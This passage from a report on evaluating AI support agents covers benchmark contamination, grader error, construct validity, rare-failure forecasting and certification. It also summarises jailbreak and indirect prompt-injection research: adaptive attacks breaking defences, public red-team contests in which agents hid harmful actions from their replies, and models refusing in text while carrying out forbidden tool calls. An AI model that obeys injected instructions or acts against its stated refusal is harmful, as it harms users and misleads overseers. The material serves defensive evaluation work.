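A model's training data may have included the test questions, or even the answers. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 test cases come from a public benchmark. A model that has memorised those answers will pass those cases even if it would fail new ones, so a cautious tester can rely only on the other 1,000. The upper limit then rises from 0.06 to 0.3 per cent. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from existing ones, which makes such contamination more likely.

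The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format can raise a model's score, just as memorising answers can. Tuning the agent's prompt on the final test cases inflates the score in a similar way. Withholding the questions, as NIST does in its AITE programme, guards against both practices. A tester who has to use public questions can change the names, amounts and order of events, then see whether the score falls.

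### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the tester knows which replies are failures. Suppose instead that a language model grades 10,000 of the bank agent's replies, and 50 of them (0.5 per cent) are real failures. The grader catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly fails 1 per cent of the good replies.

| | Grader fails the reply | Grader passes the reply | Total |
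|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good replies | About 100 | About 9,850 | 9,950 |
| All replies | About 145 | About 9,855 | 10,000 |

The grader gives a failure rate of about 1.4 per cent, nearly three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the "failures" are good replies, because the grader wrongly fails 1 per cent of good replies and there are 199 of those for every bad one. It would fail about 50 of 5,000 replies from a perfect agent, so a test that requires a clean run can't rely on it alone.

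A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the result. Let *r* be the failure rate the grader reports, *c* the share of real failures it catches and *a* the share of good replies it wrongly fails. Then:

true failure rate = (*r* − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*)

For the bank, this is (0.01445 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), which gives 0.5 per cent again.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, along with a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the grader. In their main example, the grader passes 90 per cent of correct answers but also 30 per cent of wrong ones. Its raw scores are too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75 per cent and too low for those above it, which makes good and bad models look more alike. In one case, they needed about 200 human-labelled answers to estimate accuracy within a range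 narrower than 10 percentage points.

That range is far too wide for the bank. If people check 200 good replies and find that the grader wrongly failed 2, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. The corrected failure rate could then be between zero and about 1.5 per cent. Having people read the 145 replies that the grader failed takes less work. They would confirm 45 of them, and dividing by 0.9, the share of real failures that the grader catches, gives an estimate of 50 failures. The tester still has to measure that share on known failures, and no correction will reveal a kind of failure that the grader never detects.

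Graders can also favour one product over another. A grader that is lenient towards long, polite replies may miss more failures by an agent that writes them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers not to take a correction for grader bias from one model and apply it to another without justifying it. In a close comparison, even a modest bias left after correction can put the wrong product ahead.

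*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) proposes a measure of this weakness. The tester adds an irrelevant feature to the replies and counts how many of the grader's correct verdicts become wrong. If 120 of 800 correct verdicts become wrong, the grader's "bias sensitivity rate" is 15 per cent.

A grader that gives consistent scores can still be wrong. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, researchers graded the same transcripts three times. The scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points for two agents. When the researchers reran the agents from the start, the standard deviations were 1.21 points for one model and 0.70 for another. These variations did not change the models' ranking, but a grader that made the same mistake every time would also give consistent scores.

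### Whether the test measures what its name says

A large sample and a perfect grader are of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose a tester gives the bank's agent 5,000 requests for account numbers, and it refuses them all. The tester calls the result a "privacy score", but the agent might still reveal that someone is a customer or describe her recent purchases. The result supports a narrower claim, that the agent refuses requests for account numbers.

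Many benchmarks have this weakness. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmark papers published at leading conferences up to 2024. Of the benchmarks, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. People define "harmlessness" differently, for example. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample that two of them coded, so the percentages may not be exact.

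Tests of agents can also contain faulty tasks or scoring. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some tasks asked for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that did not allow changes, and the benchmark counted an empty reply as a correct refusal. Rabanser and colleagues later used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

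Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success only when the agent has succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. A tester can catch the crudest faults by running one agent that does nothing and another that refuses everything. If either gets a good score, the test needs repair before anyone uses it to judge a product.

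Comparing several tests can reveal subtler faults. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Convergent validity requires different tests of the same quality to give related results, so two privacy tests should broadly agree on which agents protect privacy best. Discriminant validity requires tests of different qualities to give distinguishable results. If the privacy score always rises and falls with a politeness score, the privacy test may be measuring politeness instead. Both checks need results from many agents, so the owner of a shared standard is better placed to run them than a tester with one client.

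### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test can give some information about rare failures even when every reply passes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a failure, instead of recording only whether it did. They call this the query's elicitation probability. One message might produce a bad reply once in a million attempts and another once in 10,000, but a tester who tried each once would probably see two passes.

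The forecast depends on how much riskier the riskiest queries become as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should therefore have an exponent of about 2.7, or a failure probability of 0.2 per cent, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have a probability of about 1.7 per cent. This example uses two points, but the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

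The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single riskiest query, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low matter more than those that are too high, because they make a product look safer than it is.

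The method assumes that future queries will be like the test queries, so it would not account for a new trick, or for a hospital that starts using the agent for children. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test. Relying on ten queries also makes the result sensitive to chance. They took most of their probabilities directly from the model's internal calculations, which an outside tester may not be able to see. The alternative is to ask each query many times. In one experiment they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million replies in all.

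Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by sampling from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correcting the result for the alteration. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the replies. But the tester needs access to the model's internals, which the vendor of the support agent may not have either. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a tester needs to try different wordings as well as repeat the same one.

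For the hospital group, a forecast is more useful as a warning than as a pass mark. If a forecast of 1 failure in 10 million is off by a factor of ten, the true rate could be 1 in a million, which across the group's conversations means one medical error a month instead of one every ten months. But if the forecast rises steeply for a certain kind of message, the vendor can send those messages to a nurse before any patient receives a bad reply.

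## What can adversarial testing show about robustness?

The forecasts and failure rates above assume that future messages will resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker has no reason to write such messages. Suppose one message in 100,000 makes the bank's agent reveal a stranger's balance. An honest customer will probably never send it, but a thief will look for it and can send it repeatedly once he finds it.

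Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that message *x* makes the agent break a rule. Tests of ordinary use estimate the average of *f*(*x*) over the messages customers send. The thief looks for the message with the highest *f*(*x*) among all those he could write. The average may be close to zero while the highest value is close to 1, so a low average is weak evidence of how the agent will respond to him.

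Attackers have two main methods. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the rules set by the developer or vendor. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the agent reads while working for somebody else. The hospital's agent might find such instructions in a referral letter.

### Repeated attempts

By the same arithmetic as for a clean run of tests, an attacker who makes *k* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, succeeds at least once with probability:

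1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 9.5 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 tries, a 63 per cent chance in 1,000 and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. A program can send 3,000 messages quickly unless the vendor limits it.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in adversarial testing. A single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time in ten attempts, and 63 per cent of the time in 100. If the attempts had been independent, those last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent.

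The gap arises because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a safety report that accompanies a new model) describes a test in which the model operated a computer in 14 scenarios and an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. With the model reasoning before it acted and no extra safeguards, 0.54 per cent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All the successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one successful attack. A bank would want to know whether its own agent's work resembles the vulnerable scenario.

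Other departures from independence help the attacker. He learns from his failures, so his 500th attempt may be far more likely to succeed than his first. He can also pick the easiest scenario and ignore the rest. But the vendor benefits if it notices the failed attempts and blocks him.

### Published defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Some of the defences add protective wording to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some place a separate filter around the model, and the rest rely on a secret that the attacker is not supposed to know. Most of the original evaluations had found that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or generic attack programs with small budgets.

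The researchers' programs proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to write a better attack. One program ran 32 sessions of five rounds each for every test case. It did badly against one defence at first, had a few partial successes midway and then improved rapidly. The researchers also offered a total of $20,000 in prizes in a contest where more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

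Most of the defences failed against more than 90 per cent of the attacks. Two defences that relied on prompt wording had let through as little as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adaptive program got past them more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. The most resistant filter failed 71 per cent of the time. In a subset of scenarios that both people and a program attacked, the program succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

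This is strong evidence that the original tests were too easy, but weaker evidence about the resources an attack requires, because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and asked only whether each defence could be broken. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so these percentages don't provide a reliable ranking. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

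### Public contests against commercial models

The bank is more likely to buy an agent built on a leading commercial model than one of these research defences. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest to attack such agents with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times for a share of $171,800. The 44 scenarios gave each agent a job, simulated tools and rules to follow. Software judged the entries first, and government experts settled appeals.

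The contestants caused more than 62,000 violations and broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks in the chat. A vendor that tests only what users type could therefore miss the attacks that succeed more often.

Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single attempt caused a violation in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten attempts were enough to cause a violation in nearly every scenario. The attacks had already worked on at least one model, so these figures reflect what happens once skilled attackers share their successes, rather than what a beginner would achieve. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

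The contest's successor gave attackers a harder task, which was to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so the contestants had not run out of ideas when the contest ended.

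These rates are lower than those of 2025, but the scenarios, rules and contestants had all changed, so the fall does not measure progress. The new contest made attacks easier by showing attackers the whole preceding conversation and exactly which action to aim for, but harder by not letting them adapt their approach over several turns.

Attacks that beat a strong model often worked on weaker ones too. In a replay set, the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who uses only attacks that beat weak models will therefore learn little about a strong one.

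Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacking agents in the form companies deploy, which is closer to what the bank would buy.

### Have attacks become more expensive?

Breaking the best-defended models now takes much longer, at least for some goals. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) said that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI had still broken every system it tested. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI needed six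 hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

Developers' own figures have improved too. Anthropic replayed 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's contest in the first quarter of 2026. The chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. OpenAI states in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests chosen by OpenAI, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than Sol, but gives no figure.

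The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. The table compares three versions of GPT-5.6 in Anthropic's replay and in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Anthropic's replay | Average success rate, OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 per cent | 3.77 per cent |
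| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4 per cent | 3.32 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 per cent | 2.94 per cent |

Sol is the most robust of the three in the first test and the least robust in the second. OpenAI also reported that Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks. VentureBeat warns that comparisons between developers are unreliable because each one reports different tests.

In Anthropic's coding test, the attack success rate fell from 7.03 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 0.56 per cent for Opus 5. Some of that improvement may reflect the fact that the automated attacker had learned its methods on earlier models. Someone who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. When Anthropic published these results, it was still setting up a contest in which people would attack the model directly.

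The evidence suggests that known kinds of attack now take more effort against the best-defended models, but none of these results shows that a determined expert would fail.

### What a failed attack leaves open

If a tester gets an agent to reveal a customer's balance even once, the agent has a weakness under the conditions of the test. Failing to get the balance shows for certain only that this search, with this budget and access, found nothing. Nasr and colleagues accordingly describe the aim of a good evaluation as trying as hard as possible to break the defence and failing.

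Automated attackers sometimes earn a high score without achieving the goal, so Nasr and colleagues verified every successful attack by hand. Real successes can also be unreliable. Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them against the same models. The bank should still treat an attack that works one time in ten as a real weakness, because the thief can keep trying.

When attacks fail in a test, other attacks may still succeed. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded with its strongest safeguards on, while attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without them. The result was reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It is impressive, but the test didn't cover an attacker with 10,000 attempts or a better idea. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security,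 made the same point about a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts had failed. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in general but sees real progress in specific cases.

A search that finds no weakness is still evidence of robustness, and the evidence is stronger when the search is better. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its agent has a serious weakness. If the testing team would find such a weakness 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. If the team would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 47 per cent. The bank could estimate the team's skill with planted weaknesses, just as the hospital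 group could test its nurse with planted errors. But the bank would learn little from this about kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

### What a certificate of robustness covers

Cryptographers can do more than search for attacks. They define security against every attacker who has limited computing power, and prove that a system meets the definition if certain mathematical problems are hard. Researchers have found similar guarantees for language models, but these cover narrow sets of messages.

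Suppose the bank's filter recognises "tell me my neighbour's balance" as a forbidden request, and attackers try to disguise it by adding text to the end. The filter can check the full message, then the message without its last token (a word or part of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the message if it recognises any version as forbidden. One of those versions must be the original request, so no addition of up to 20 tokens can get it through, provided the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this guarantee covers about 10⁹⁴ messages, far more than anyone could test.

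The guarantee covers only attacks in that set, so it doesn't apply if an attacker adds 21 tokens, puts the extra words in the middle, or asks the same thing in Welsh. It also depends on the filter recognising the original request as harmful, which no proof covers. Checking 21 versions of each message also raises the risk of false alarms. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the filter could block as many as 21 per cent of honest messages.

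A statistical certificate instead bounds the failure rate over a distribution of messages. A tester might combine 200 openings, 50 pretexts and 300 requests to make 3 million possible attacks, then try 3,000 of them at random. If none succeeds, the zero-failure bound from ordinary testing puts the failure rate across the whole collection at no more than 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Up to 3,000 attacks in the collection could still work within that bound. An attacker needs only one of them, and can also try attacks outside the collection.

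Both kinds of certificate need a precise description of the inputs they cover. For images, researchers can define a small change as a numerical distance between pixel values. Language has no equally good measure, because two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word, and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. As a result, nobody has a formula that picks out every way of asking for a stranger's account balance.

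A proof also depends on its assumptions. The paper that introduced MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, had the word "provable" in its title. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and flags a possible attack if the agent takes the same actions. The researchers' program beat MELON 76 per cent of the time when given no information about how it worked, and 95 per cent when given full information.

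The vendor can guarantee protection against all possible language by enforcing it where language has no effect. If the refund tool has the £100 limit built in, a proof needs to consider only amounts. A look-up tool that returns only the verified caller's records can similarly protect balances. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it. But no such tool can guarantee that the hospital's agent will never tell a patient with chest pain to wait.

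### Ratings by effort, as for safes and locks

Every safe can be opened, but buyers find it useful to know how long that takes. The American testing company UL gives a safe the rating TL-15 if its door resists a specified set of tools for 15 minutes of working time. That rating is useful to a jeweller whose guards arrive within ten minutes. Similarly, a tester could rate the support agent by the effort needed to break it, without claiming that it is unbreakable.

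The idea has merit, because a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours would discourage many casual attackers and give the vendor more time to notice the others. A buyer can also combine a rating with its own controls. Suppose the vendor blocks an account after 15 suspicious attempts, which give an attacker a 2 per cent chance of success. If he can open 50 accounts, and each gives him an independent chance, his overall chance rises to 64 per cent. He would struggle to open 50 accounts at the bank, which checks the identity of every customer. At the retailer he may need only 50 email addresses, so the same rating would be worth much less there.

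The comparison with safes also fails in other ways. Opening one safe does not open others of the same model, but a successful message can be copied. If seven hours of expert work cost £700, it would not be worth doing for a single £100 refund, but someone who used the result 1,000 times would pay 70p per refund. A rating therefore measures the effort of finding an attack, which may be far greater than the effort of reusing it. Tools for attacking models also change faster than tools for opening safes. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A rating in human hours is a poor guide to how well a system would resist an attacker who has such a program.

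An effort rating is still useful if the tester dates it and describes the attack fully. The tester should state at least six things.

| What to state | Example for the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| Skill | Two teams of three people who have broken comparable agents, each with one person from banking |
| Time | Up to 40 hours per team, including preparation, with the time of the first success |
| Attempts | Up to 5,000 messages per team from 20 accounts, with the usual blocking switched on |
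| Access | The teams may read the system prompt and a description of the filters, but cannot see inside the model |
| Goal | Obtain the balance of a customer who has not given permission |
| Success rule | The agent reveals a planted balance, a second person confirms it, and the tester reports how often the attack works again |

A robustness rating depends partly on the attacker's skill and goal. A single expert may decide the result. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one person supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Without that person, the same models would have looked safer. The goal matters just as much. Davies said that AISI needed five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only ten minutes for other harmful content. An agent therefore needs a separate rating for each serious goal.

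The definition of a successful attack can halve the reported success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its published rate was 8.5 per cent because an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done. A bank that lost money would care about the loss whether or not the agent disclosed it. The definition of an attempt has an even larger effect. Contestants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Across all models, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 per cent of submissions.

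Time is the easiest figure to misread. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour, a 40-hour search without success is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an average time to success of only about 13 hours. A vendor that advertised a "40-hour" agent after such a search could therefore mislead customers. Other teams may also be faster, so the tester should report each team's time separately and mark unsuccessful searches as unfinished.

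## Does a test result hold for another customer, or after an update?

Suppose the support agent passes a thorough test at the retailer, and the vendor offers the same report to the bank and the hospital. All three agents run on the same model, but they have different instructions, documents, tools and users. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some evidence about the model carries over to other customers, but failure rates often do not. Even the retailer cannot rely on its report indefinitely, because the developer or the vendor may change the agent after the test.

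### What changes from one customer to the next

The vendor writes a new system prompt for each buyer. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of instruction, such as answering directly, refusing anything harmful or asking for clarification. They then separated two quantities that a refusal rate mixes together. Discriminability, *d′*, is how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, *c*, is how reluctant it is to refuse anything at all. If a model refuses a share *H* of unsafe requests and a share *F* of safe ones, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

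- *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- *c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

Instructions had little effect on *d′*, which averaged 2.46 when the prompt favoured direct answers and 2.25 when it favoured relying on evidence. They had more effect on *c*, which averaged 0.55 under prompts to answer and 0.30 under prompts to refuse, and was lower under prompts to refuse for all 13 models. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74 to 82 per cent, and of safe requests from 4 to 7 per cent. A hospital that asks for a stricter prompt may therefore get a more cautious agent with no better judgement. A report on the model's judgement might still hold there, but the model's refusal rates would need a new test. The evidence is weaker for the most advanced models, because three of them answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

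When an agent has tools, its actions may not match what it writes. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields, including finance and employment. Models sometimes refused a request in writing while carrying out the forbidden action through a tool call. This happened 219 times even under prompts that stressed safety. In the worst case reported in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a model's tool behaviour contradicted 66 per cent of the refusals it had given in chat. A test of the retailer's chat replies is therefore poor evidence about whether the bank's agent will block the right card. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports a case in which removing a tool that the agent never used changed the model's choice of action, so the vendor cannot assume that deleting the refund tool leaves the hospital's agent otherwise the same.

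Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five research agents. This changed everything around the model at once. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model and method | Model alone | Inside the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, direct request | 2 per cent | 2 to 72 per cent |
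| GPT-5.2, adaptive attack | 56 per cent | 36 to 76 per cent |
| GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | 2 per cent | 38 to 60 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, adaptive attack | 10 per cent | 28 to 66 per cent |
| GPT-6 Luna, adaptive attack | 2 per cent | 8 to 30 per cent |

Some agents made GPT-5.2 safer under attack, and none made GPT-6 Luna more willing to answer direct requests. The direction of the change therefore depends on the combination of model and agent. The exact percentages are less reliable, since each request counts for two percentage points and the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once. Lee and colleagues cannot say whether instructions, documents, tools or repeated calls to the model caused the changes, so the effect of documents alone remains hard to judge. In a Singapore pilot, *Measuring What Matters* found notably different responses from two public chatbots, but their settings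 and context both differed.

A reply that is acceptable for one group of users can be harmful for another. "Rest and drink plenty of water" may be harmless to a shopper who mentions a headache, but not to a patient with heart failure whose doctor has limited her fluids. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticizes most safety tests for examining isolated prompts and replies without considering who will use the system. Similarly, if every test message was in English, the result provides no direct evidence of how the agent will respond to a patient who writes in Polish. The tester would also have to check that the grader can grade Polish replies as well as English ones.

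The hospital might also ask the vendor to fine-tune the model, or train it further on the hospital's own examples. Early studies, on models since replaced, showed that this can undo safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that 340 hostile examples were enough to remove GPT-4's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work in which only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the damage depends partly on which harmless examples the trainer chooses.

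More recent results for medical models are mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. The UltraMedical models were safer than their originals, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The hospital should therefore treat a fine-tuned model as a new one, even if its medical knowledge has improved.

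Some protections carry over. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using 55 tasks with a file system, then tested them with eight other kinds of tool, including databases and online shops. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 41.0 to 63.4 per cent of the time. The MAGE defence reduced this to between 15.9 and 33.6 per cent, and the paper's own method did better in nearly every case. Other protections carry over only to similar tasks. In *SINGED* (2026), making agents compare all their options reduced hidden harmful actions from 22 to 4 in 108 trials on new versions of the original task. On different tasks it made almost no difference, with 25 harmful actions in 60 trials compared with 26 in 60. A vendor that fixes a fault at the retailer should therefore check that the fix also works at the bank.

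### Reusing part of the evidence

A laboratory that tests a kettle can accept an earlier report on its thermostat, provided the kettle uses the thermostat within the voltage and temperature limits in the report. The vendor could likewise divide the evidence about its agent into component reports, each covering one part, such as the model, and listing the conditions under which the results hold. Each buyer would then test only where its own setup differs from what the reports cover.

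| Evidence from an earlier test | Conditions | What the bank still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell common hazards from harmless requests | Same model version, host and language, with no further training | How often the agent refuses under the bank's prompt |
| The look-up tool returns only the verified caller's records | Same code and permissions | Whether the bank's identity check works |
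| The output filter catches account numbers | Same filter and number format | The bank's own formats, and numbers written as words |
| The grader's error rates | Same grader, instructions and rule | A sample of replies that people have graded under the bank's rule |

The evidence about the look-up tool is the easiest to reuse, because its code enforces the limit whatever the model writes. Reusing the grader requires more caution. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 model graders new definitions of safety. The graders rarely changed their verdicts when a new definition conflicted with the one they had already learned. A grader that worked well for the retailer might therefore keep passing replies that the bank's rule forbids. One grader may still handle simpler tasks for several buyers. In the Singapore pilot, one grader detected refusals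 well for both chatbots.

The bank can also check a reused result by running some of the retailer's cases through its own agent. Suppose the original failure rate was 0.2 per cent. If the bank's changes have raised it to 20 per cent, as one research agent did for GPT-5.2, 50 cases will almost certainly reveal the increase. If the rate has only doubled to 0.4 per cent, 300 cases will show no failure about 30 per cent of the time. A short test can expose a large change, but a serious failure such as revealing a stranger's balance still calls for a full test or a tool that makes it impossible.

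### A certification scheme built from separate checks

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026), propose a formal way to combine evidence about different parts of an application. A certification authority first names a property, such as security, and lists the behaviours that would satisfy it. It arranges the checks for these behaviours in a branching diagram. The checks cover up to four subjects: the model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its responses in use, and whatever it produces, such as a file of code. An accredited laboratory then follows six steps:

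1. It marks every check as having no evidence yet.
2. It picks a starting check that it has not yet run.
3. It runs the check, records the evidence and uses the result to choose the next one. If the application writes a file that runs several copies of a service, for example, the laboratory checks how the file divides traffic between them.
4. It removes failed and unused checks, along with any that depended on them.
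5. It looks for at least one complete route from the starting checks to the overall verdict. If there is none, certification fails.
6. If there is a route, the authority issues a signed certificate containing the original diagram and the behaviours that the laboratory verified.

A language model may solve the same problem in different but equally acceptable ways, so a test can allow more than one way to pass. A conventional test with one expected answer would fail some good solutions.

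The researchers tried the scheme on an application that checks the security of cloud computing systems, certifying each of its three modules separately. One module recommends security checks from a list. The researchers shuffled the list and measured what share of the recommendations changed. The average ranged from 52 per cent with Gemma 3, the smallest model, to 76 per cent with DeepSeek-R1. Whether the module received a certificate would depend on how much change the authority would tolerate.

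A second module, which explains technical results to ordinary users, failed because it used too many unfamiliar words, though its sentences were short enough for a final-year school pupil. The last module writes files that install software. With Qwen3-Coder, it always included the required security settings. With the older Code Llama, it passed at two of four levels of prompt detail, although at one of those levels only 1 file in 10 was secure. That was enough because the rule required just one secure file in ten attempts. The rule is sensible if another program reliably selects the secure file, but a bank that used the first file it received would have little reason to trust the certificate.

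Bena and colleagues show that a laboratory can carry out the procedure and use it to fail a poor module, but they did not test whether a certificate holds for a second customer. The separate subjects should make reuse easier, because a laboratory could keep the evidence about the model's training and repeat only the checks that a new prompt affects. But developers often keep that training secret, so the authority has to leave it out or rely on documents. Somebody also has to list all the acceptable behaviours by hand, which would be much harder for open-ended conversation than for an installation file. Bena and colleagues leave the rules on certificate lifetimes to future work.

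### When the agent changes after the test

A vendor often reaches a model through a general name, or alias, which the developer can redirect to a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while changing the model behind it through ten documented releases in 19 months. Of the nine developers examined, five explain how to choose a fixed version and two publish a list of which version each alias currently uses. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they receive is the one described in the developer's safety report. Anthropic came closest, by naming the version it had tested.

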